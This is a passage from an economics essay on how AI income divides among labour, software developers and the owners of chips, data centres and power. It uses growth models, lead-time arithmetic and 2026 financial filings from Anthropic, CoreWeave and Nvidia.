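Two forces act on the share of income that goes to capital, meaning the machines. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, then

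capital's share ÷ labour's share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

When inputs are complements, ρ is negative, so adding more capital for the same tasks lowers capital's share of income, as in the software example. Letting machines take over more tasks raises that share. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and ten times as much capital as labour, capital gets only 9% of income if machines do half the tasks, but 89% if they do 90% of them.

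This suggests that owners of improving software can offset its tendency to become cheap at tasks it already does by extending it to new tasks and charging for those. Which effect is larger depends on how fast each happens. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Capital's share of income rises from zero to about one third and stays there, even as the fraction of tasks that people do approaches zero. Faster automation could push capital's share towards 100%. The share also goes to 100% in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where the spread of machines to new tasks outweighs Baumol's effect even though tasks are complements.

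Which input is scarce can also change as automation proceeds. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy with fixed amounts of capital and labour. Almost all the gains from early automation go to labour, because labour is scarce. Once machines can do enough of the tasks, labour stops being the bottleneck, and the returns to capital grow faster than output. Automating every task only doubles output if the economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labour, but raises it elevenfold if there is ten times as much capital as labour.

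### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measure how strong such bottlenecks have been in the United States. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" because total output cannot exceed the output of the weakest one.

Their most useful evidence on who gains is the history of computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers became so cheap that their share didn't rise even though they spread so widely. This is what we would expect with an elasticity below 1, but it should also worry infrastructure owners. Computing hardware was the abundant input for most of that history, and it is scarce in AI today only because demand has outrun what the factories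 can make.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. They base this on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which typically find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies cover the economy as a whole, but AI may replace people more easily than earlier machines did.

They also work out what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and the rest stayed the same. If those tasks now receive a share s of all income and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

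(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, making everything it does infinitely productive would raise output by only 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, an estimated third of the economy, would raise output by 50%, or more than triple it if the elasticity were 0.75. In each case, the infinitely productive tasks earn no income because their output is free, so the whole gain goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce.

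Software can still benefit people through consumer surplus when its share of income is zero. Coey (2025) points out that under cost disease, an industry's share falls because its product has become so abundant that its price plummets, and that people's lives may still change greatly.

In the long run, a small set of tasks could decide where the income goes. If machines eventually do every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share rises to 100%. If 3% of tasks always need people, capital's share falls to zero. If the human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, it stays near today's level. When the model is set to match American business since 1950, growth looks almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. But if all machines improve as fast as computers have, and eventually do every task, growth explodes by about 2060. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each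 other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. The slower forecast assumes that AI will take over tasks at roughly the pace of past machines, which AI researchers dispute.

In both of these models, human labour is the bottleneck and "capital" includes both chips and software, so they can't show how chip owners and developers would divide capital's income. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) comes closer, with a model in which AI can do all work given enough computing power, and income goes to computing power and human skill. Computing power eventually takes over all the work that growth depends on, and its share of income tends to 100%. Better algorithms make this possible because they turn computing power into work, but they earn nothing themselves in the model. An owner who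 could withhold the algorithms could demand part of the income, so Restrepo's result is best read as what happens when everyone has access to them.

### When scarcity keeps paying

If AI makes many things cheap, people may spend the savings on things that AI can't make more of, such as land in a good location. Song Zichen's *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* models this with people who buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply and everything else. The rent on the fixed good is proportional to the resources that remain after producing the automated good, so it rises only when total spending on automated goods falls, which a lower price per unit doesn't guarantee.

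Suppose an economy has resources worth 100 and uses 40 of them to make the automated good. In the simplest version of the model, the rent on land, the fixed good, equals the remaining 60. Now suppose the cost of each automated unit halves. If people buy the same quantity, production uses only 20, and the rent rises to 80. If they buy three times as much, production uses 60, and the rent falls to 40. Whether rent rises or falls depends on how quickly people tire of extra units of the automated good. The exact proportions come from the preferences Song assumes, but the general point is more robust, since money people spend on more AI can't also bid up the price of land.

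Computing power is more complicated, because AI runs on it. Song compares two cases. In the first, customers want a fixed quantity of AI services, and the owners of a fixed stock of chips receive 35% of what customers pay. Better software lets the same chips meet that demand with fewer other resources. Competition pushes the price down to cost, so the total payment shrinks towards zero and the chip owners' income shrinks with it. In the second case, customers want more requests served than the chips can handle. They bid the price above cost, and the difference goes to the chip owners for as long as the limit binds. In Song's simulations, the owners' rent falls from 64 to practically zero in the first case and rises from 446 to 607 in the second. The numbers are synthetic, so only the direction of each change is meaningful.

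The first case seems to contradict the earlier example, where infrastructure owners gained in every row, because the two make different assumptions about demand. The example values each unit of output equally, however much there is, as if customers could never have enough, whereas Song's first case assumes that they already have enough. Suppose new software raises the number of medical questions a data centre can answer from 1 million to 10 million a day. If hospitals want 20 million answers, all of its capacity is still worth bidding for. If they want 2 million, most of the data centre stands idle and its owner can charge little more than the running costs. A fixed stock of chips therefore earns lasting rent only if demand for AI stays ahead of the output that software can get from those chips.

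### What happens when supply responds

High rents also encourage people to build more infrastructure. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and software at 10, the single unit of infrastructure earned 1.65. If a competitor builds a second unit, each unit earns 1.39, and the income of software owners more than triples, from 0.17 to 0.56. If infrastructure eventually reaches 10 as well, each unit earns 0.50, as it did at the start. If keeping a unit in use costs 0.50, the rent has then disappeared, although infrastructure owners as a group still receive half of an output ten times as large as at the start.

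How long the rent lasts depends on how long it takes to build more supply. A chip design that existing factories can make within a year protects its owner's rent less than a grid connection with a seven-year queue. A sole supplier could also choose to build slowly, because new capacity would lower the price of what it already sells. In a software-only takeoff, the stock of chips hardly grows by definition, so existing chips could earn high rents throughout, provided that demand keeps up.

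Software supply can respond much faster because copying a program costs almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues assume that digital software spreads to all available computing power, and leave out the patents, copyrights and secrets that might prevent this. If a rival can run an equally good model on its own chips, the original developer can't charge even the marginal product given by the formula.

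## Whether an AI developer can keep the gains from better software

Any number of developers can use the same training algorithm at once, whereas a chip can do only one developer's work at a time. A better algorithm is therefore hard to charge for once rivals know it. Economists use the term appropriability for how much of an innovation's value the innovator can keep rather than lose to rivals and customers. For an AI developer, this depends mainly on how long rivals take to get the same improvement and how far ahead the developer gets in the meantime.

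### How an advance reaches rivals

Researchers take what they know to their next employer. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition between AI developers, reports that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and that three years later its best model ranked close behind OpenAI's. Sometimes most of a company moves at once, as in March 2024, when Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. People who change jobs also know which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save the new employer a lot of computing power.

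When an AI developer publishes an idea, everyone can use it, including competitors. Google researchers developed and published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At the end of 2023, Google DeepMind had 7% of the market for generative AI, while OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold OpenAI's models, had a combined 69%.

Rivals can also find an improvement independently. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, although OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret. That count doesn't show how much the rivals rediscovered and how much they learned from former OpenAI staff or from GPT-4's answers.

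In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This copies what the model can do but doesn't reveal the algorithm that produced it. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation. Anthropic's revenue over those months was about $33 billion, so these customers paid it roughly $2 billion. If the experts are right, rivals are paying a good deal to copy Anthropic's models, though presumably less than the copies are worth to them.

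Some developers release open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) for free and run the model on their own computers. Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why Meta did this with its Llama models. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model didn't undercut its main business, and its first Llama was too far behind the frontier to compete any other way. A developer that is behind can thus push the price of its own level of capability to zero, and the leader can then charge only for what its model does better.

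Anyone who stole a model's weights would get the finished model in one step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei adds that no security incident prompted the delay.

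### What slows rivals down

Secrecy protects a developer's gains better when an advance consists of many small improvements, since a researcher who leaves may know only a few of them. It would also help more if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would know the details and be able to take them to a competitor.

A rival that knows the algorithm still has to pay for a training run. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. But this cost protects the newest models from imitation much better than older ones. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, an equally capable model would cost about $22 million to train a year later and less than $4 million after two years.

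A rival that steals the weights also needs chips to run the model. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it can serve about a tenth as many customers. Renting more chips isn't always possible. Even Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers were willing to supply, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

The number of chips a developer has also affects how much it gains from a leaked algorithm. An algorithm that doubles what each chip can do is worth about ten times as much to a developer with a million chips as to one with a hundred thousand. If every algorithm leaked immediately, developers would differ mainly in how many chips they had. The gains from better software would then go to whoever had the most chips, or to customers if competition was strong enough.

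Finally, copying takes time. Training a new model takes about three months, so a rival that starts distilling the leader's model today will probably finish after the leader has a better one. This delay matters more when the leader is improving quickly.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers have equal numbers of chips and make the same progress, except that one is always three months behind. The leader's advantage in algorithmic efficiency is then

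2^(length of the lead ÷ time for efficiency to double)

The length of the lead stays the same in every row below:

| Time for efficiency to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 4.6 months (Epoch AI's sixfold a year) | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 months (three times that pace) | 3.8 times |
| 2 weeks (ten times that pace) | 90 times |

When software efficiency doubles every six months, a developer three months behind the leader can match it by using about 40% more chips. When efficiency doubles every two weeks, the follower would need 90 times as many chips, which no close rival has and nobody could build in three months.

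This is the strongest reason to expect a software-only takeoff to concentrate income. The leader doesn't need to lengthen its lead or keep any secret for more than three months. The two-week case is extreme, but the Forethought simulations described earlier suggested that progress might become more than ten times faster than it has been recently. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

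Leaks would reduce the advantage. If efficiency doubles every two weeks, it doubles six and a half times in three months. If the follower immediately learns of improvements that account for half of those doublings, the leader is only 9.5 times as efficient as the follower. If they account for four fifths, the advantage falls to 2.5 times, which a rival could offset with two and a half times as many chips. So a leader that leaks most of its improvements might still keep a larger advantage in a fast takeoff than a leader with no leaks has today.

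A model stolen today will be out of date within a year. Theft would be more damaging if the model could itself do AI research, because the thief would get the leader's automated researchers as well as its product. A thief with about as many chips as the leader might then keep pace.

Efficiency also has diminishing returns. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold. At that rate, a 1.4-fold advantage adds about 2 points and a 90-fold advantage about 29. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points. So a 90-fold advantage would produce a much better model, but customers would not find it 90 times better. No one knows whether this rate holds over such a large range.

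The advantage would also shrink once progress slowed. Suppose the leader runs out of easy improvements, and its efficiency starts doubling every six months instead of every two weeks. The follower is still improving at the faster rate, so three months later the leader is again only 1.4 times as efficient as the follower. The large advantage therefore lasts at most three months longer than the rapid progress. To profit for longer, the leader would have to use that time to gain something rivals couldn't copy, such as long contracts or physical assets.

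### Economies of scale and price wars

Ordinary economies of scale may also leave developers with few competitors. Korinek and Vipra describe a large fixed cost for pretraining a model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each kind of use, and a low cost for running it. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per task to run, a developer that sells a billion tasks has an average cost of $2 per task, while one that sells a hundred million has an average cost of $11. The larger developer can charge a price that would bankrupt the smaller one. The same model can also edit text, check computer code and plan holidays, so a developer can spread its training costs over many industries.

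In an earlier version of the paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek concluded that these costs push the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. They also listed first-mover advantages and shortages of talent, data and computing power as obstacles to new competitors. The market could then "tip", as the leading firm's larger revenue pays for better models that attract more customers, until no one else can afford to compete. They suggested that governments might have to regulate the most advanced developers like public utilities.

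But competition had become fierce by November 2024, when they published the later version. On a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers, OpenAI's best model would beat Google's about 55% of the time and Anthropic's about 58% of the time. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months and cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. Many observers thought developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra call this close to Bertrand competition, the economists' name for the undercutting described earlier. In the example above, the price would fall to the running cost of $1 per task, and no developer would recover the $1 billion it spent on training.

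Economies of scale and price wars can easily occur together. When much of the cost is fixed, a developer that has already trained its model is better off selling at almost any price above its running cost than not selling, even if that price doesn't cover the cost of training. A price war like this can last only while investors cover the losses, and it could end with most developers leaving the market. Low prices today are therefore weak evidence that AI will stay cheap.

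New entrants limit what a surviving developer could charge. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three best models, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. That may no longer be true in a fast takeoff, because the best models would improve much more in 17 months than they did while xAI was catching up.

Being first can also bring in revenue after the technical lead has gone. In November 2024, OpenAI still led in users and revenue, although its best model was only slightly ahead of its rivals'.

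### How long a lead pays now

AI developers still have only short leads over their competitors. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He runs one of these companies, but critics also think the lead over China is short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for many years of slower development and says the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

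The best open-weight models now come from China, so Amodei's range also roughly indicates how long a developer has before a free substitute for its newest model appears. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, a lead of 6 to 12 months is an efficiency advantage of about 2.4 to 6 times. For routine work, many customers might accept a free model that far behind. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, expects that as tools for adapting models get simpler, more companies will have a credible alternative to frontier models for at least some of their work.

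PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analyst's note, estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of 6 to 12 months but argues that switching costs last longer. Its example is Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which customers have built into their systems for testing and releasing software. Open-weight models may match its scores without replacing those connections. But contracts give Anthropic little protection, so a customer willing to redo the technical work can leave quickly. Franzen reports that customers who pay by usage supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment.

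In October 2026 Anthropic filed *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. Lorica and Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, both report from it that models no more than about six months old bring in over 80% of the company's revenue, which Lorica gives as the figure for the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic released models at regular intervals and each model's revenue fell by a constant percentage each month, an 80% share would mean that a model's revenue halves about every two and a half months.

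But a model can lose its customers faster than its developer does. Many people who stop using an older Claude model probably switch to a newer one, so the 80% figure is a better measure of how long a model earns money than of how long a developer's lead does. A developer that stopped releasing models would keep many of those customers until a rival offered something better, but to hold on to them after that, it would have to keep paying for research. Lorica points out that each expensive generation of models has to bring in enough extra demand to justify its cost.

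Anthropic's third quarter is more informative, because the company fell behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it struggled against OpenAI that quarter, when users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the previous quarter. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which cut its growth by roughly a tenth.

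So a few months of weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth without reducing its revenue. This evidence covers only one quarter in a market that was growing very fast, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that AI use falls in the summer. In a market that had stopped growing, the same lapse might have reduced Anthropic's revenue.

### Selling the model or keeping it

A developer that can't keep rivals from copying what it sells might not sell it. It could use its best model only for its own research, or to compete in other industries. If its stock of chips is fixed, serving customers also takes computing time away from research.

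Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month when all its chips serve customers. For one month it moves half of them to research, which costs it $50 million in sales. The research doubles the amount of work each chip can do. If the price per task stays the same and there is enough demand, the developer then earns $200 million a month and recovers the lost sales in about two weeks. If its rivals make the same improvement and the price halves, it still earns $100 million a month and never recovers the lost sales.

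It would do even worse if it skipped the research while its rivals went ahead, because its chips would bring in only $50 million a month at half the price. Each developer therefore has a reason to do the research even if it expects customers to get the whole benefit. Anthropic seems to see its position similarly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

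A developer could use its model to enter other industries and sell finished products, such as software, legal work or new drugs, instead of access to AI. Rivals couldn't query the model, so they couldn't distil it, and the developer would keep the profit that its business customers now make from using it. Those customers spend far more on everything else than on AI. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that it accounted for less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter.

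The same figure supports an argument for selling access widely. Most of AI's value probably lies in uses spread across the economy, where customers have the data, licences, staff and reputation that a developer lacks. Korinek and Vipra cite a healthcare provider that adapts a model using its own records of past treatment. A developer that wanted to replace its customers would have to acquire these assets industry by industry, and its remaining customers might leave once they saw it as a competitor.

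A small share of a very large market can also be worth more than all the profits of one industry. According to Lorica, Anthropic's prospectus estimates that knowledge workers produce more than $40 trillion of value a year. Lorica warns that this is much more than the revenue AI developers can expect. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, less than 0.2% of that value. If AI developers could collect 1% of it, they would receive $400 billion a year without having to run hospitals or law firms themselves.

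This is a good argument as long as AI needs a lot of help from the businesses that use it. If a model could run most of a business by itself, the customer would contribute less and the developer would have more to gain by competing with that customer. Some uses already need few outside partners. AI research is the clearest example, since the developer has the chips, data and staff. A profit-seeking developer might therefore keep its best model for its own research for a while and sell older or weaker versions to everyone else.

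Developers are already considering something similar, though for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees doubt the two companies can ever safely release their most powerful models. According to Faisal's summary of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether…* (2026), staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, offer narrower products to a limited number of customers, or stop training stronger models. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

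A model kept internal, for whatever reason, can still speed up its developer's research, but customers don't benefit from it directly and rivals can't distil it. In the November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

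How much progress a developer loses to such delays depends on how fast efficiency is improving. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it rises about 7% during the 14-day delay and about 23% during the six-week delay to pretraining. If it doubles every two weeks, it rises by factors of 2 and 8 during the same delays. Anthropic would lose less than this, because it can continue some research during both delays. But a restriction that a developer can easily tolerate today could make it lose the lead in a takeoff, unless its rivals accepted the same restriction.

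Withholding new models for long would also put sales at risk, since customers move to the newest model quickly. Anthropic could survive lost sales for some time. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, though its commitments to buy computing power are rising steeply. Davidson and colleagues' "rapid" scenario takes only months, so a developer with that much money could keep its best models to itself throughout the takeoff.

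## What the owners of chips, data centres and power collect

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar it earned on computing power and infrastructure. Its October prospectus and the amendments it filed in November give an unusually detailed account of what an AI developer pays infrastructure owners. OpenAI has not published a comparable filing.

### Anthropic's computing bill

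*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic earned about 69 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), the company's explanation is that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Because Anthropic had reserved that capacity before demand surged, its suppliers received little of the extra revenue.

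Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but its computing costs rose by $4.3 billion to $9.9 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. About half of those costs, $5.0 billion, went on computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice because it needed more than it had reserved. It had to pay the current market price, which was much higher than the price under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, although a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed.

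Most of this money pays for research and development. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, and less than a third of it went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is under $3 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Infrastructure owners therefore depend mainly on developers' willingness to invest in better models. If developers decided that more research was no longer worth the cost, they would want far less computing power, even if customers used AI as much as before.

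### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By Tully's count, the October prospectus lists seven infrastructure contracts worth about $630 billion, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that. A month earlier, Reuters had reported a total of $518 billion from a confidential draft. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, gives the draft's figures for each partner, which can be set beside the October ones:

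| Supplier | September draft, $ billion | October prospectus, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| SpaceX's AI subsidiary | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 |
| Chip leases linked to Broadcom | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Others, by subtraction | about 20 | about 79 |
| Total | 518 | about 630 |

Larger deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google account for about half of the difference. The rest probably comes from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. The prospectus is the better source because it is public and more recent.

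Anthropic has since published a higher total of its own. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, puts all purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The October version left that total blank. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes about $213.8 billion of it as less certain, because one side can end the contract or the supplier still needs financing, a site or a permit. The total excludes further Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

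These payments are spread over many years, but $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). So Anthropic has to keep growing or pay its suppliers with investors' money. It has more of that money since its November stock-market listing, which sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion worth (Anthropic, 2026).

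### How the contracts divide gain and risk

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose a developer has promised a cloud company at least $10 billion a year, then finds an algorithm that halves the computing power each task needs. If demand doubles, the developer sells twice as much for the same bill and keeps the gain. If demand stays the same, it needs only $5 billion of computing but still owes $10 billion. The contract protects the cloud company's income when better software leaves its chips idle.

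Anthropic's minimum payments to the three companies total $276.2 billion, which Sean calculates is about $34 billion a year. Its own customers have promised to pay it much less. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would lose revenue long before its suppliers did.

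The suppliers still carry some risk. They have to deliver the capacity before they get paid, and Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. A minimum payment is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt. The SpaceX deal offers the least protection, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in January and March 2027.

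When Anthropic leases equipment, another company pays for it and Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Builders use these signed leases to borrow. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's chip leases and data centres. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. They are perhaps claimants too, since part of each rent payment goes to them as interest.

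Broadcom, which works with Google on its AI chips, can collect interest as well as rent, because it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of its rent as notes instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is normally 9% a year and is added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $100 of unpaid rent grows to $156 in five years. Anthropic blacked out the price of the chips, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the rent exceeds Broadcom's costs.

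Cloud companies also own part of Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in stages that depend on how much computing capacity arrives. The agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, unless the investor waives its cap. Most of the shares held by the two companies carry no votes, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

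These stakes only partly align the two sides' interests. If Amazon charged Anthropic $1 billion less for computing, it would get back at most $120 million through its shares. The analyst Nick Patience put Anthropic's value at the listing near $1.5 trillion, so a 12% holding would be worth about $180 billion. By comparison, Amazon's contract guarantees it $110 billion of revenue over ten years, before costs. Amazon may therefore gain more from owning part of Anthropic than from selling it computing power.

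Such gains can remain unrealised for a long time. Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

### What scarcity does to prices

CoreWeave is the best-known "neocloud", a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* that in the third quarter of 2026 CoreWeave earned money at a rate of about $9 million a year for each megawatt its data centres used. Its chief executive said new four- and five-year contracts were moving to $20–25 million per megawatt, and some capacity was selling, apparently on shorter terms, for more than $40 million per megawatt.

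Anthropic's filing points to a similar price. According to Tunguz's report on the filing, short-term computing power cost up to $13 per chip per hour, or about $114,000 a year for a chip in constant use. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws 150 to 180 kilowatts. If Anthropic rented chips like those at that top price, it paid the equivalent of $45–55 million per megawatt a year, or somewhat less counting the power used for cooling.

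Part of the price of short-term computing is a premium for getting the chips immediately. At CoreWeave's prices, a customer who could wait for a long contract would pay 40–50% less. If Anthropic could have saved the same percentage on the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term computing, it paid a premium of at least $2 billion, more than its operating loss that quarter.

Customers seem to want more AI than the available chips can supply, which is the condition described earlier for lasting scarcity rent. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures were 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

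High prices haven't made CoreWeave profitable:

| CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | $ million | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,661 | $1.00 |
| Adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation | 2,260 | $0.62 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 1,890 | $0.52 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 379 | $0.10 |
| Net interest | 846 | $0.23 |
| Net loss | −709 | −$0.19 |

CoreWeave's margin is 62% before depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. Most of that margin pays back what the company spent on chips and other equipment, so most of it is not scarcity rent. CoreWeave's lenders collect more than what remains after depreciation.

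CoreWeave's finances could soon improve, because most of its revenue still comes from contracts at older prices. If its present data centres earned $20 million per megawatt, its quarterly revenue would be about $8 billion, and it would make a pre-tax profit of more than $3 billion instead of a loss. In practice, not all of the extra revenue would be profit, because the new contracts are for new equipment that CoreWeave has yet to pay for.

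Nvidia keeps much more of what it charges. *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* (防冷涂的腊, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the AI industry, puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, at 71.1% in its 2026 financial year and 74.9% in the following quarter. Revenue in that quarter was $81.6 billion, so gross profit was $61 billion, more than three times Anthropic's revenue in its best quarter. Nvidia still has to pay for research out of this, but it owns no chip factories, so depreciation takes a much smaller share of its margin than it does of CoreWeave's. The other 25 cents of each dollar of revenue includes payments to TSMC and memory makers, who also earn profits.

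### A rough division by layer

Tunguz combined such figures to estimate how gross profit divides among five layers. He converted every price to dollars per watt of computing per year. The middle column below is the difference between what a layer charges and what it pays the layer beneath it:

| Layer | Charges | Keeps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | $0.80 | $0.80 | 3% |
| Data-centre building | $1.98 | $1.18 | 5% |
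| Neocloud | $9 | $7.02 | 28% |
| Company running the model | $15 | $6 | 24% |
| AI application | $25 | $10 | 40% |

This is a rough estimate, as Tunguz acknowledges. The largest share depends on his assumption that applications have a gross margin of 40%. If the margin were 20%, the application's share would halve and the neocloud's would rise to 37%. He also counts all of the power plant's revenue as profit and leaves out the cost of training models, which is most of what an AI developer spends on computing.

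These figures also leave out the chip maker, because they show the neocloud's share before depreciation. If depreciation takes 52% of revenue, as at CoreWeave, about $4.65 of the neocloud's $7.02 pays for equipment, and much of that $4.65 is Nvidia's gross profit. The neocloud keeps about 9% of the total before interest. The physical layers could collect over a third of the money while the companies that rent out the chips make little or nothing.

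### Whether physical limits spread the gains

Whether a physically constrained takeoff would spread income more widely depends on how many companies compete within each layer:

| Layer | Share of the largest firms | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips (GPUs) | Nvidia, about 90% | 2023 |
| Cloud computing | Top three, about 74% | 2023 |
| Chatbot website visits | ChatGPT 52.7%, Gemini 27.3%, Claude 8.9% | May 2026 |

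The figures in the first two rows come from an OECD report of July 2026, which the Chinese analysis summarises. They are old for such a fast-moving market, and the chip figure covers GPUs but not the custom chips that Google and Amazon design. Website visits don't measure income, and they miss most business use.

The top three chatbots get 89% of visits, a larger share than the top three cloud companies have of their market. But the chatbot market is much less stable. A year earlier, ChatGPT's share was 76.4% and Gemini's was 8.9%. Britain's competition authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change their main supplier each year, and that Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

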